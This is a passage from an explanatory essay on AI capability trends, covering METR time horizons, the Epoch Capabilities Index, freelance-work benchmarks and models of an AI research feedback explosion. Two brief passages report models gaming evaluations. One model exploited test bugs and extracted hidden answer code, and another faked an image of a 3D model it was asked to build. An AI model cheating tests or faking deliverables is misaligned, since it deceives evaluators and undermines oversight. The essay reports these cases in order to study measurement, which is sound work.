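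An AI system's time horizon is based on how long tasks take humans, not, as people often assume, on how long the system can work on its own. AI agents are usually several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people who were new to the task, as a freelancer would be, so someone who already knew the project might finish much sooner.

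### How fast has the horizon grown?

In the original data, which ran from 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. METR (2026) enlarged the task set in January and got 196 days for 2019–2025, slightly less than seven months. Growth since 2023 has been faster. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the doubling time in METR's current fit as 129 days, a little over four months, with a 95% range of 104 to 158 days. It also lists these readings from METR's data file:

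| Model | Release | 50% horizon (95% range) | 80% horizon (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
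| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

METR described the Mythos result as "at least 16 hours", the upper end of what it could measure. Only five of the 228 tasks take humans that long. If a model succeeds on nearly every task, the data would barely distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from one of 200.

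METR therefore needed longer tasks, and on 20 November 2026 it published results from a new set in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

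The new set also included tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics.

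Companies were able to expand reinforcement learning quickly because they had used little compute for it before. Once it takes up a large share of training compute, they can expand it only as fast as total compute grows, which may also slow the growth of the horizon.

### How reliable are the readings?

The longest tasks matter most for measuring the newest models, and they are the hardest to time. Of the 31 tasks in the January set that take eight hours or more, METR (2026) had timed humans on only five and estimated the times for the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives this as one reason recent readings are much noisier than those of 2025. Small choices in the analysis also affect results more as models approach the top of the scale. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting in March, the estimated time horizons of recent models fell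 by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, including the attempts in which people failed. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number leaves the growth rate unchanged, but it would still change a forecast date. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which would move the date by about five months at the recent pace. ErnestScribbler could not test one possible bias. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the times for those tasks are too short compared with the others, and the true growth is faster than measured.

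In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) questioned whether every doubling of the time horizon represents the same amount of progress. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of its length. When Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of this relationship from the data, difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily outside that range. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

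The best models were in this easy range from GPT-4's release in 2023 until around the end of 2024, so some of the growth in those years was less impressive than it looked. But growth remained rapid above that range. In the METR measurements that Epoch AI collected, OpenAI's o1 had a time horizon of 39 minutes in December 2024, and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 289 minutes eleven months later, which means the horizon doubled about every four months.

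Cheating is a newer problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any other public model METR had run in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a 95% range of 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The choice of scoring rule can therefore change the result by more than four and a half doublings, or as much as a year and a half of progress at the recent pace.

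The most serious doubt about METR's scale is whether its tasks resemble ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of the scale with data from OpenAI and Google on tasks inside the companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. The slower growth matters because, if both horizons doubled every four months, the 33-fold gap would mean a delay of only about 20 months. A few months is a short period for estimating a growth rate, but if the difference in growth lasts, METR's doubling time will be a poor guide to progress on real work.

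### How does the Epoch Capabilities Index combine benchmarks?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and it stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often reach this point within two years. Tracking progress over a longer period therefore means linking results from tests that were useful at different times, but few models have been tested on all of them.

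The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Ho and colleagues gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s, and assumed that

score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope is how quickly scores rise with capability. A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the known scores.

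The method depends on overlap between the tests that different models take. If an old model took an easy test and a medium one, and a new model took the medium test and a hard one, their scores on the medium test show how far apart they are. Epoch AI can then place the new model on the same scale even though it never took the easy test. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Nguyen and Fithian point out the trade-off with METR's approach: the index can combine many benchmarks, but its points, unlike hours of human work, have no meaning outside the scale.

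To measure the growth of the index, Epoch AI took 149 models released from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record when they came out. It fitted one straight line to these records, then two lines joined at the date that gave the best fit, which was 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year afterwards, a speed-up of 85% that Epoch rounds to 90%. A gain of 20 points, the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, would take almost two and a half years at the earlier pace and less than 16 months at the later one.

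The speed-up is probably real, but its size is uncertain. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis on resampled data, the 90% range was 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. Two lines did better than one in 80% to 90% of the resamples, depending on how heavily the test penalised the extra complexity. Epoch did not compare them with a smooth curve, so the analysis can't distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one. METR's horizons show a similar speed-up of about 40% from October 2024. Both speed-ups roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more spending on reinforcement learning.

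There are signs of another speed-up since. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers one company's models. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, those models' capabilities have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't properly check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

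The index and the time horizon can be roughly compared. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the index rose by 20 points and the horizon rose from 19 minutes to 137, or 2.9 doublings, so one doubling corresponds to about seven points. At 15.5 points a year, the horizon would double every five to six months, somewhat more slowly than METR found. This is reasonable agreement for a conversion based on only two models, but both measures rely on tasks with checkable answers and could fail to capture the same abilities.

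### How long until AI can do a month-long task?

If METR's trend continues, the time horizon would reach a working month, about 167 hours, in April 2028 with a seven-month doubling time or June 2027 with a four-month one. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, has a horizon of 16 hours, so the horizon must grow by a factor of 167/16, or 10.4. That is log₂ 10.4 = 3.4 doublings, which take about 24 months at the slower rate and 14 months at the faster one. The table shows how the date depends on the starting point.

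| Starting point | Doublings needed | At four months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, April 2026 | 3.4 | June 2027 | April 2028 |
| 8.5 hours, the bottom of the range for Mythos | 4.3 | September 2027 | October 2028 |
| 55 hours, the top of the range | 1.6 | October 2026 | March 2027 |
| 3.1 hours, the horizon at 80% success | 5.8 | March 2028 | August 2029 |
| 40 hours, the working week reported in November 2026 | 2.1 | July 2027 | January 2028 |

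Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the date by nine months at the faster pace and sixteen months at the slower one. The higher threshold matters because few employers would accept a month of work with a 50% chance of being useless.

Progress over the past year fits the faster pace better. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4.9 hours in November 2025. Doubling every seven months would raise that to about 16 hours a year later, and doubling every four months would raise it to 39. Cotra's similar calculation, at the long-run rate, gave somewhat less than 20 hours for the end of 2026. The reported time horizon of a working week is close to 39 hours, although METR measured it with a different set of tasks.

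If that pace continues, around the middle of 2027 the best AI systems will succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled newcomer a working month (167 hours). The tasks would still be self-contained and scored by a computer, whereas most month-long projects involve working with other people. The calculation only estimates when AI systems will reach that task length, which is not a threshold for superintelligence.

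## Can those measurements be extended as far as superintelligence?

Extending a trend only makes sense if equal steps on the vertical axis mean the same thing all the way up. Statisticians call a scale with this property an interval scale. Celsius is one, because a rise of one degree is the same amount of warming at 10° as at 30°. But 20° isn't twice as hot as 10°, because Celsius has an arbitrary zero. Ratios need a true zero, as on the Kelvin scale. Saying that AI is improving faster than before therefore requires at least an interval scale, and saying that it is twice as capable also requires a true zero.

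The choice of scale also changes the apparent pattern of progress, as with the chess programs that improved linearly in Elo and exponentially in the odds of winning. Measured by percentage score, the same progress eventually slows almost to a stop. Suppose a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 100 Elo points a year. Every 400 points multiply its odds of winning by ten, so its odds are 10 to 1 after four years and 100 to 1 after eight, while its score goes from 50% to 91% to 99%. Ord doubts that researchers agree on which scale is the natural one, or even that there is a correct answer.

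### Does AI capability have a usable scale?

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argued that no existing measure of AI has a good vertical axis. Interpreting a score means inferring the ability tested from the result, and then inferring the ability people care about from the ability tested. If Alice gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test and Bob gets 4, Alice is probably better at maths, but that doesn't mean she is 50% better. Scores that are loosely related to an ability can still put people in the right order, but the relationship must be very tight for the distances between scores to be meaningful. In February, Lizka (2026) had made a similar complaint in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* about people who look for speed-ups in scores that have no natural units.

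The distances in the Epoch Capabilities Index come from the S-shaped formula that links capability to benchmark scores. Under that formula, moving from 27% to 50% on a benchmark is the same gain in capability as moving from 73% to 88%. Lewis notes that a formula with straight lines fits the scores just as well, but concedes that switching formulas would not change the broad picture.

He worries more that the tests change along with the models. Benchmark designers want tests that separate the best current systems, so newer tests may respond more sharply to small improvements. The index corrects for this by giving each benchmark its own slope, but that works only if all benchmarks follow the same basic curve. Lewis found that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. Many of them test mathematics, coding and long chains of reasoning, the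 strengths of the reasoning models that arrived at about the same time.

METR's task set has a similar join between very short software actions and longer tasks, and progress appears to speed up near it. The 2024 speed-up in both measures could therefore come from a shared flaw. Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive, since the index would also show steeper slopes if it had handled the new tests correctly. Still, this possibility makes the agreement between the index and the time horizons weaker evidence of a real speed-up.

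Time horizons may not avoid the problem, even though hours have a true zero. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which more than doubled the horizon, would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis finds this absurd and suggests that the time people need for a task rises exponentially as the task gets harder for them. For example, METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as its hired testers on tasks from METR's code, though few people would call them ten times as able. On this view, the logarithm of the horizon is closer to capability, so exponential growth in the horizon would mean linear growth in capability.

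Commenters on the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* mostly accepted its argument but differed on what to do about it. One pointed out that temperature was also hard to measure, since thermometers built on different principles agree only where their makers calibrate them to agree. Engineers cope by choosing a concrete outcome and checking which measurements predict it. Lewis is less hopeful, because early thermometers differed by small distortions, whereas measures of AI produce curves with entirely different shapes.

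Another reader endorsed revenue, one of the economic measures that Lewis considers least bad. The reader added that if the trend continued, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of gross world product in about three years. That is implausible even though dollars have equal steps and a true zero, so a good scale is not enough to make an extrapolation believable.

Lewis's argument weakens claims about speed more than claims about dates. If the time horizon reaches a working month in June 2027, that date is the same whether the chart shows hours or their logarithm. The scale affects the forecast date only because forecasters tend to extend whichever line looks straight, so their choice of scale determines which curve they extrapolate.

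### When a measure goes to infinity

Some measures of AI could reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. For example, a system might complete 90% of its tasks and improve by one percentage point a month. It would fail once in 10 tasks on average at first, once in 20 after five months, and once in 100 after nine months. After ten months it would no longer fail, so the average number of tasks per failure would be infinite. That number follows the formula 100/(10 − t), with t in months, which is a hyperbola with a finite-time singularity, even though the completion rate rises in a straight line to 100%.

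Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for an infinity that comes from the way something is measured. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had one at the event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can escape. Physicists took decades to establish that this singularity disappears in other coordinates, while the one at the centre does not.

Ord thinks METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the average time between failures. A system with an infinite time horizon would complete tasks like METR's with perfect reliability, however long they were. It might still be poor at learning on the job, learning from few examples or having original ideas, none of which the tasks test. Another system could be far more capable at the same kind of work, solving harder problems with much less computation. An AI could therefore have an infinite time horizon and still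 be less intelligent than a human.

Yet Ord also shows that many pairs of measures are "similar", meaning that whenever either grows without limit, the other does too. Elo and the odds of winning are similar, so a researcher looking for a finite-time singularity can track either one. The average run between failures and the percentage of successes are not similar, because the percentage stops at 100. Computing efficiency and general ability may not be similar either. Ord is unsure that today's methods, even with unlimited computing, would produce a system that excels at tasks whose answers no computer can grade.

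The same protection doesn't extend to slower kinds of growth. Ord notes that a quantity can grow faster than exponentially while its logarithm does not. This limits how useful his result is for forecasting superintelligence, which is a finite level of ability. A process could pass that level without heading for infinity, and the date would depend on the finite part of the curve.

### Do higher scores mean better work?

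Researchers can check Lewis's second step, from the ability tested to the ability people care about, by giving models real jobs. Epoch AI gave models work its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would grade a person's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. The two were also close on the capability index, at 164 and 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

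For the next round, described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, including two successors to models from the previous round. Those two led the index with nearly the same score, but Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on Epoch's tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. No model met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

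One research organisation's tasks are a narrow sample, and a different sample reversed the result. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, despite its weakness in software engineering. Lewis expected rough measures at least to put models in roughly the right order, but near the top the order seems to depend on whose work the tasks are drawn from.

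The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it consists of 240 projects collected from 358 freelancers and worth $144,000 in total. The projects include 3D modelling, architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each AI result with the version a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's version is at least as good. The best system scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* gave Fable 5.2's score as 41.3%.

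This is strong evidence that AI can do much more paid work than it could a year earlier. However, some of the gain by mid-2026 came from the Center for AI Safety giving the newer models up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticised drafts.

The rise also shows how much a forecast date can depend on the scale. The success rate went up more than sixteenfold, while the failure rate fell by only two-fifths, from 97.5% to 58.7%. The table shows when the score would reach 90% under three simple assumptions, each of which fits the first and last scores exactly.

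| Assumption | Date of 90% |
|---|---|
| The score gains the same number of percentage points each month | February 2028 |
| The odds of success grow by the same factor each month | August 2027 |
| The score itself grows by the same factor each month | February 2027 |

The third assumption cannot hold as a long-run forecast, because the score would pass 100% a few weeks later. The first would also put the score above 100% eventually. The second never does, but that alone doesn't make it right.

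The Center for AI Safety also tried to calculate time horizons from these projects, but found that the method didn't work. METR's formula assumes that AI does worse on tasks that take people longer, but on the freelance projects, success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with length. Models could make some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they failed at some jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music. If the success rate were perfectly flat, the formula would give a 50% time horizon of zero to any model that succeeded on less than half the projects, and an infinite one to any model that succeeded on more than half, even if it failed on 49% of them.

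Grading is also difficult. The Center built an AI judge and calibrated it on older models, where its average score was about the same as human evaluators'. On two newer models it ranked the results well but scored them too high, giving GPT-5.5 17.9% where humans gave 6.3%, and Claude Opus 4.8 18.8% where humans gave 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of its 3D model, and a judge would have had to open the 3D model itself to notice.

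### What score would count as superintelligence?

A perfect score on the Remote Labor Index would mean only that AI matched a hired professional on every project. Superintelligence is a much higher standard, so it lies above the top of the index's scale.

The time-horizon thresholds that Lewis discusses are for automating human labour, a lower bar than superintelligence. METR and others favour one month, while the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has considered horizons from about 3 to 125 years at 80% success. That range spans only 5.4 doublings, so it changes the forecast date by less than two years if the horizon doubles every four months. At that pace, the horizon would grow from Claude Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours in April 2026 to 3 years around the end of 2029 and 125 years in about September 2031, counting 2,000 working hours to a year.

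Lewis objects that this kind of forecast can be too convenient. The trend is in task length, measured in hours, and the claim that AI will transform the world once it can handle tasks of a certain length depends entirely on that threshold, which nobody can test until AI reaches it. Exponential growth keeps an error in the threshold from shifting the forecast date much, but only if some task length really does correspond to the ability in question. Ord's argument about infinite horizons suggests that no task length may correspond to superintelligence.

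The capability index has no obvious threshold either. Lewis asks whether anyone should care about it reaching 300. At 15.5 points a year, the record would rise from GPT-6 Astra's 166 to 300 in less than nine years, but the formula doesn't tie 300 to the abilities of the best humans.

Others define the threshold in words. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines artificial general intelligence as AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people do with a computer. Mollick, a business professor, judged in November that Fable 5.2 "almost" met this definition, and that its gaps had become harder to describe because they were no longer simple mistakes. A reader who replied to Lewis runs Q16, a company that asks a panel each quarter how close AI is to a defined threshold. The panel answers in probabilities, which have a clear scale, but the reader conceded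 that defining the threshold raises the same problem.

A threshold for superintelligence could be set by comparing AI directly with the best people in each field, much as the Remote Labor Index compares it with ordinary professionals. Chess has had such a comparison for decades, because programs and people can play each other and the rules decide who wins. Formal mathematics allows a similar comparison, because a proof checker can verify the proofs. But in fields where human experts have to judge the work, they would be grading a system that understood the subject better than they did.

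## What must be true for AI research to accelerate itself?

No scale in use specifies what level would count as superintelligence, and extending a trend assumes that whatever has driven it will continue. Some forecasters therefore model what would happen if AI did the research that improves AI. Good made this argument in words, and twenty years later Solomonoff (1985) put it into equations in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*.

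Ord gives a simplified version in which computers take two years to double in speed and AI systems do all the research behind each doubling. Once the computers are twice as fast, so are the researchers, and the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months, then three months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, because 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4.

Solomonoff's own model was slower, because people still did part of the research and somebody had to buy the machines. Let c be the size of the computer science community, machines included, with the human part set to 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, starting at 1, and R the yearly spending on machines. Then

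dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = mc

where m = (ln 2)/4, so that people alone would double x every four years. More machines make computing cheaper faster, and cheaper computing buys more machines. For any positive R, c reaches infinity at a finite date. If the first year's spending would buy machines equal to the whole human community, Solomonoff calculated that this takes 4.6 years. At a tenth of that spending it takes 11.1 years, and at a hundredth 21.5.

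In 1985, Solomonoff guessed that ten thousand machines with the power of a human brain, enough to match the research community, would cost $100 million by 2025. If human-level AI had been invented by then and $10 million a year were spent on the machines, the community's capacity would start to accelerate in 2025 and become infinite in about 2036. He didn't expect it to actually reach infinity, but he thought a hundredfold growth in those 11 years very likely.

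The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that computers don't need to improve exponentially to reach infinite speed in a finite time. Suppose the first generation of machines takes two years to design the next, and the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first. The design rounds then take 2, 1/2, 2/9, 1/8 years and so on, which adds up to about 3.3 years. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the rounds take 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 years and so on. Each round is still shorter than the last, but the total grows without limit, so the machines never reach infinite speed.

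### The feedback equation

Most recent models are about software, because an AI company can put a better program to work almost immediately, whereas better chips need new production lines. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use an equation that economists developed for the growth of ideas. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. Their equation is

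dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the research effort spent improving it. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ = 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ = 0.5. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, A^(−β)E^λ, which falls as the software improves unless effort rises enough to compensate.

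Now let AI do all the research. If A measures efficiency, software that is twice as good lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A. Substituting this gives

dA/dt = cA^(1+ε), with ε = λ − β

where c is a constant. The growth rate is now cA^ε. If λ is larger than β, then ε is positive and the growth rate rises as the software improves. The same condition is often written with the returns ratio, r = λ/β, which must be above 1. At exactly r = 1 the growth is exponential, and below 1 it keeps slowing down.

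To see why r above 1 gives a finite date, let g be the growth rate at the start and A₀ the starting quality. The solution is

A(t) = A₀/(1 − εgt)^(1/ε)

The bottom of the fraction reaches zero at t = 1/(εg), and A becomes infinite.

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39 and ε is 0.39. They start with software efficiency doubling every 4.5 months, a growth rate of (ln 2)/4.5 = 0.154 a month. Li and colleagues calculate that the equation then reaches infinity after 1/(0.39 × 0.154) = 16.65 months. Because growth speeds up even during the first doubling, that doubling takes only 3.9 months. If it instead takes the full 4.5 months, the equation reaches infinity after 19 months. Li and colleagues offer these figures as illustrations, not forecasts.

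Chan and colleagues stop short of infinite growth and calculate that progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take five weeks. In this model, the time left before growth becomes infinite is inversely proportional to the current growth rate, so a tenfold speed-up comes when nine-tenths of the time has passed. Software would by then be about 370 times as efficient as at the start, and the forecast depends on r staying near 1.39 throughout. That is a strong assumption, because researchers estimated r from past data. Recent history includes a larger improvement, though. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

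The letter r does not mean the same thing in all of these models. Ord uses it for the whole exponent on A, which is 1 + ε in the notation here, rather than for the returns ratio. With Chan and colleagues' values, both quantities are about 1.39, but only because β happens to be close to 1. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, the returns ratio would be 2 and Ord's exponent would be 1.3. Both pass 1 at the same point, so either can be used to determine whether growth explodes.

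Ord also points out that the equation describes a labour explosion. As A rises, more AI researchers can run on the same chips, but the equation doesn't make them any smarter. It could underestimate AI's effect, since AI could also work on its own intelligence, or overestimate it, since a huge number of mediocre researchers may never find what one excellent researcher would.

### How do researchers estimate r?

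If software has improved at a steady rate, then r, the ratio λ/β, equals the growth rate of software quality (A) divided by the growth rate of research effort (E). This is because steady growth requires A^(−β)E^λ to stay constant, so β times the growth rate of A must equal λ times the growth rate of E. If software quality grows faster than research effort, r is above 1.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), written for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made such estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers in each field as a stand-in for research effort. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues cite 90% ranges of 1.069 to 3.212 for language models, and 0.727 to 2.094 and 0.380 to 2.708 for the other two fields. Only the range for language models lies wholly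 above 1.

The next table shows how much difference this makes. It keeps β at 1.01 and the starting pace at a doubling every 4.5 months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Equation reaches infinity after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.727 | 21% longer | Never |
| 1 | The same | Never |
| 1.1 | 7% shorter | 64 months |
| 1.39 | 24% shorter | 16.65 months |
| 2.094 | 54% shorter | 6 months |

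Even a perfect estimate of r would not determine the date, because the date depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio. Chan and colleagues' λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. That is odd, since researchers working at the same time usually duplicate some of each other's work, and economists normally keep λ at 1 or below. Ho and Whitfill concede that such values are unrealistic and that the two exponents can't be estimated separately from the data. If r stays at 1.39, the model reaches infinity after 23 months when λ is 1, instead of 17, and after almost four years when λ is 0.5.

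Counting papers is also a crude way to measure effort. Residual connections, which help signals pass through many layers of a network, came to language models from computer vision, so counting only papers on language misses some of the work that improved them. Ho and Whitfill therefore made a second estimate from OpenAI's spending and staff since late 2022. Computing for research grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled. If computing gets two-thirds of the weight, based on its share of the research budget, these figures imply an r of about 0.96, below the threshold. But the growth rate of efficiency is disputed, and the newer estimate of sixfold a year would put r above the threshold, at about 1.56.

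Other errors could make the estimate of r too low or too high. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it would raise r. But Chan and colleagues note that software and computing power improved together, and that some software gains appear only at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, helps far more when trained with a lot of computing power. If computing power were fixed, such gains would be smaller and r would be lower than in the historical data.

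Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have learned most of what they can from historical statistics and should now run experiments. An AI company could give randomly chosen researchers larger or smaller computing budgets and compare what they discover. It could also test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, and separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data. Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to settle everything. A test at the largest scale costs as much as training a leading AI model, which few organisations can afford, and the results of a good experiment can still be used in a flawed model of research progress.

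### More than one feedback loop

AI could do research on more than software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which discoveries in one make research in others more productive. For instance, better AI researchers design better chips, which can run more AI researchers. There is also an economic loop, because higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

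Two feedback loops can accelerate progress together even when neither could alone. Suppose, as a simplification, that AI does all the research on both software and chips, and that the effective number of AI researchers is proportional to software quality times chip performance. Progress then accelerates if the two sectors' returns ratios add up to more than 1. Ratios of 0.7 for software and 0.4 for chips would be enough, though progress would slow down if AI improved only one of them.

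Davidson and colleagues simulated what would happen if AI took over all software research and 5% of research in other sectors. In their simulation, which is based on recent trends in AI progress, the equations reach a singularity within six years of that takeover. Converting this to a calendar date requires a forecast of when AI will be able to do all software research. The result also suggests that an explosion could happen even if r for software is slightly below 1.

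In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, the research nonprofit Forethought estimates the odds that three feedback loops could each sustain acceleration alone. Its rough estimates, based on judgment rather than measurement, are about 50% for software, 65% for better chip technology, and 80% for building more chips. The more likely loops are also slower, because designing a new generation of chips and building the factories takes years.

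To calculate a loop's strength, Cunningham and colleagues start with the percentage change in each link's output that follows from a 1% change in its input. They multiply these numbers along a loop and add the results for different loops. If the total effect of software quality on the speed of software progress exceeds 1, progress sustains its own acceleration. Because the strengths multiply, one very weak link makes the whole loop weak. If better algorithms stopped producing more capable models, for example, they could not speed up research through that loop, however good the models were at research.

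Cunningham and colleagues also state the condition in terms an AI company could measure. For AI progress to become self-sustaining, each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. A rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%. Over 20 points, roughly the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, the required rate would make research 16 times as productive, while the estimated rate would make it less than 6 times as productive. By these figures, AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, but Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising.

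### Can AI researchers do without more computing power?

Researchers have to test new training methods, and tests use computing power. If AI companies had a million extra researchers but the same number of chips, most of those researchers might be unable to run experiments. How serious this shortage of chips would be depends on whether thinking can replace experiments.

Ho and Whitfill first consider a middle case, in which research effort depends on both AI researchers and computing, with computing given two-thirds of the weight. If computing is fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers raises total effort by only 26%. The effective returns ratio falls to a third of its value, which lowers their central estimates from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.63. The explosion fails in this case because these values are all below 1.

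*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a formula that limits how far researchers can substitute for compute. Under this formula, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times. This rules out infinitely fast progress, but a year's worth of software progress would still take only about 12 days.

Forethought replies in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This works if small experiments are informative. But if researchers can trust only results obtained near the scale of the largest models, the compute saving disappears, because better algorithms make those models larger as well as more efficient, and the experiments grow with them. Chan and colleagues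 conclude from the limited data that software alone could not cause an explosion in that case. They also note that developers already extrapolate from very small training runs to large ones, and that AI researchers might learn to do it better. Nobody yet has the data to decide whether small experiments are informative enough, and this may be the most important open question about the software loop.

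Holding computing power fixed is useful for testing whether software progress can sustain itself, but it isn't a forecast. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Forethought assumes that half of recent AI progress came from more computing power and half from better software. If computing power stopped growing, software would have to improve twice as fast to keep overall progress at its old pace. If the world's stock of AI chips instead keeps growing as it has since 2022, AI progress could accelerate even if the returns to software research are too low to cause acceleration on their own.

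### What if some tasks still need people?

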